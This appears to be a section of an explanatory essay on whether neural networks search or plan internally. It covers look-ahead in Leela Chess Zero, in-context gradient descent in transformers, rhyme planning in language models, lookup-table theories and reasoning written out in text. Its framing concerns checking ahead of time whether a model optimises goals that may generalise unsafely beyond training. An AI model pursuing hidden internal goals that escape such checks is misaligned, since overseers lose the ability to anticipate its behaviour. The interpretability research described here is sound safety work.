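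### Looking ahead in chess

The previous section imagined a network that learns to reproduce a chess program's moves, and treated it as the product of a search, with no search of its own. One of the networks in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, learned in a similar way, from searches by an earlier version. The complete engine combines a network with an ordinary search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network without the search program. The network alone still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

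Researchers tested the chess network Leela using *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They made a small change to a chess puzzle, such as removing a pawn, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing its activations for one square with those from the altered puzzle. If this made Leela much less likely to choose the correct move, the replaced activations had held information important to that choice.

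The third move in a puzzle, counting each player's turn as one move, is the one the player will make after the opponent's reply. Patching the destination square of this move in the tenth layer lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the squares without a special role lowered them by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

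Leela also has *attention heads*, which move information between squares. One of them often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Cutting this single link lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. A "knight head", for example, connects squares a knight's move apart. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's square, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

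So Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles likely to require this, keeping only the 22,500 or so, out of 900,000, that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't. They also followed only the best line of play and did not test whether Leela compares it with other lines, a comparison they say one might call search. The evidence about Leela is therefore much like the evidence about the Sokoban network after the first round of experiments.

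In a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. Considering several sequences does not necessarily involve ranking them.

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these experiments on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", to find out whether its look-ahead fails there or works normally until something else overrides it. According to the subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. If so, a network can contain much of the machinery of a search and still choose moves from learned priors. A programmer who found that machinery would know what the controller can do, but couldn't predict when the controller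 would use it.

Also in 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play strong chess without an external search program. Jenner and colleagues point out that this network resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead internally. The result therefore doesn't prove that good chess can do without search, because "without search" describes what the programmers wrote and may not be true of the trained network.

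### Gradient descent inside a network

Leela's network is a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers can carry out gradient descent while they process an input. Suppose we show a network that 1 goes with 2 and that 2 goes with 4, and ask what goes with 3. We could answer by fitting a rule y = wx. Starting from w = 0, we measure the error by half the sum of the squared differences. A single step of gradient descent then gives

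w = η(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 10η.

With a step size η of 0.2, w is 2 and the prediction for 3 is 6.

A transformer can get the same answer without storing w. It weights each example by η times that example's x times the new x, which gives 0.2 × 1 × 3 = 0.6 for the first example and 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2 for the second. It then computes 0.6 × 2 + 1.2 × 4 = 6. Simplified attention heads calculate exactly this kind of weighted sum, and further layers can perform further steps.

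If gradient descent is an optimisation algorithm, a network that performs it contains an optimiser in one sense, but the weighted sum involves no competing plans. Jenner and colleagues note that this research uses networks trained specially for simple problems that a single algorithm can solve. It is doubtful that ordinary language models work the same way, because a gradient step on all the examples together gives the same result in any order, whereas rearranging the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer.

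Even a perfect match would give Filan little reason to worry, because the objective is to reduce the error on the examples. Taufeeque and colleagues object that reducing this error isn't agentic behaviour, which is the distinction Skalse draws between solving a problem and steering the world.

### Rhymes

Language models write one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, so a rhyme is a convenient test of whether they prepare for later tokens. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku does. After a line ending in "grab it", activations for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", appeared before the model began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The finding applies only to the prompts they examined.

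*What's the plan?* (2026) extends the work to 23 openly available models and separates two parts of planning. *Forward planning* means representing a later word in advance. *Backward planning* means choosing the words in between to suit it, such as writing "an" instead of "a" before a planned "elephant". Without backward planning, a model may represent the word that should end the line but not choose the earlier words to lead to it. The study reports that shifting the activations towards another target altered both forward and backward planning in models of all sizes.

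*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds less evidence of planning in the Qwen-3 family of models. Changing the activations at the end of the first line did change the rhyme in the larger models. The study then gave each model the words it had written on the way to the new rhyme, this time without changing its activations. Suppose the first line ends in "fright" and steering the model towards "sun" makes it write "and waited for the rising". If the model chose "rising" to prepare for "sun", it should have difficulty returning to a rhyme for "fright" once the steering is removed. But the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. This figure is somewhat too high, because the study used only couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly, but it suggests that their backward planning is weak.

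The caution about probes in Sokoban also applies here. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a network where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing the activations changes the rhyme, and counts only the second kind as causally active.

None of these studies shows that a model evaluates its candidate rhymes by what they would lead to. A model might produce "rabbit" because the word is more strongly associated with the earlier words, just as a person may think of one rhyme before another. The plans are also very short. Preparing a word for the end of a line is much simpler than arranging events in the world, although a model that couldn't do the first would probably do badly at the second.

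### The case for lookup tables

Some people doubt that language models search internally. In the simplest version of this view, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) holds that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Its example is "chmess", a game like chess but with slightly different rules. The theory predicts that when a task is rare, language models' performance will drop more than people's.

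This is a claim about behaviour, and failure at chmess would not rule out an internal search, because a search can be as specialised as a list of answers. Leela's knight heads, for example, follow the ordinary moves of a knight. If we changed how knights move, the heads would presumably still connect the old squares, so Leela would look ahead using the old moves and play badly.

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* proposes that a language model consists of an enormous number of small procedures, each of which does a little work on a familiar pattern and passes on the result. In the discussion under the post, defenders of this view give two reasons to think that this is not general search.

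General search seems to need a long chain of calculations on a model of the world, and a network has only a limited number of layers to do them in. To continue, it has to write a token and start again, and a token carries only about 10 bits. One participant compared this to a row of copies of the same person, where each hears what the person before has said, thinks for a second, then repeats it with one word added.

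The other reason is that training differs from evolution. Evolution tests an animal over its whole life, so an ability that helps in many situations gains an advantage from each. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to do better on particular examples, so it may make many local improvements without ever reaching a general procedure that would have helped later.

Several people replied that the bottleneck is wider than it looks. A transformer can use its activations from earlier positions as well as the words it wrote there, so far more than 10 bits get through. But this information can only move to later layers, so the length of the chain remains limited. Others thought that simple procedures might together do something very different from what each does alone.

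In the Sokoban network, each set of weights that extends a route follows a simple rule: if there is a route here, continue it to the next square. Anyone who examined one of these sets alone would call it a shallow circuit. But when the sets are applied many times, and combined with obstacles and competition between routes, they solve puzzles that no single set could. So we can't tell whether a network searches just by finding that it consists of small procedures. We also have to know how those procedures work together, and nobody has worked this out in comparable detail for the largest language models.

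The answer also affects how reassuring the sceptical view is. The post's author guessed that ordinary training makes most of the circuits safe one by one, and so makes the usual dangers of strong optimisation milder. A commenter replied that such circuits might be safe only in situations similar to those in training, which is the concern Filan started with.

### Search in plain sight

A language model can also search in writing. Asked to find a time for a meeting, it might write that Tuesday is a holiday, that Thursday is free but the room is taken, and that Friday works. The text shows the candidates, the evaluation and the choice. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which sometimes corrects mistakes in its written reasoning. Its developers call these corrections "aha moments".

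Search that a model carries out in the text it writes avoids most of the sceptics' objections. The chain of calculations can be as long as the text, and each step may be a simple response to what the model has already written. The optimiser is then the network together with its text, and the network alone might contain nothing that counts as a search. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore leave open whether modern AI agents that appear to reason also optimise a goal internally.

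We still need to tamper with the written search to check that it affects the answer. We could change "Tuesday clashes with a holiday" to "Tuesday is free" and let the model continue. If it now proposes Tuesday, the written evaluation helped to decide the answer. If it still proposes Friday without giving a new reason, it may have chosen Friday without using the written comparison. Editing a sentence is much easier than patching activations. But the sentences exist only once the model is running, so reading them can't provide the advance check that Filan asked for.
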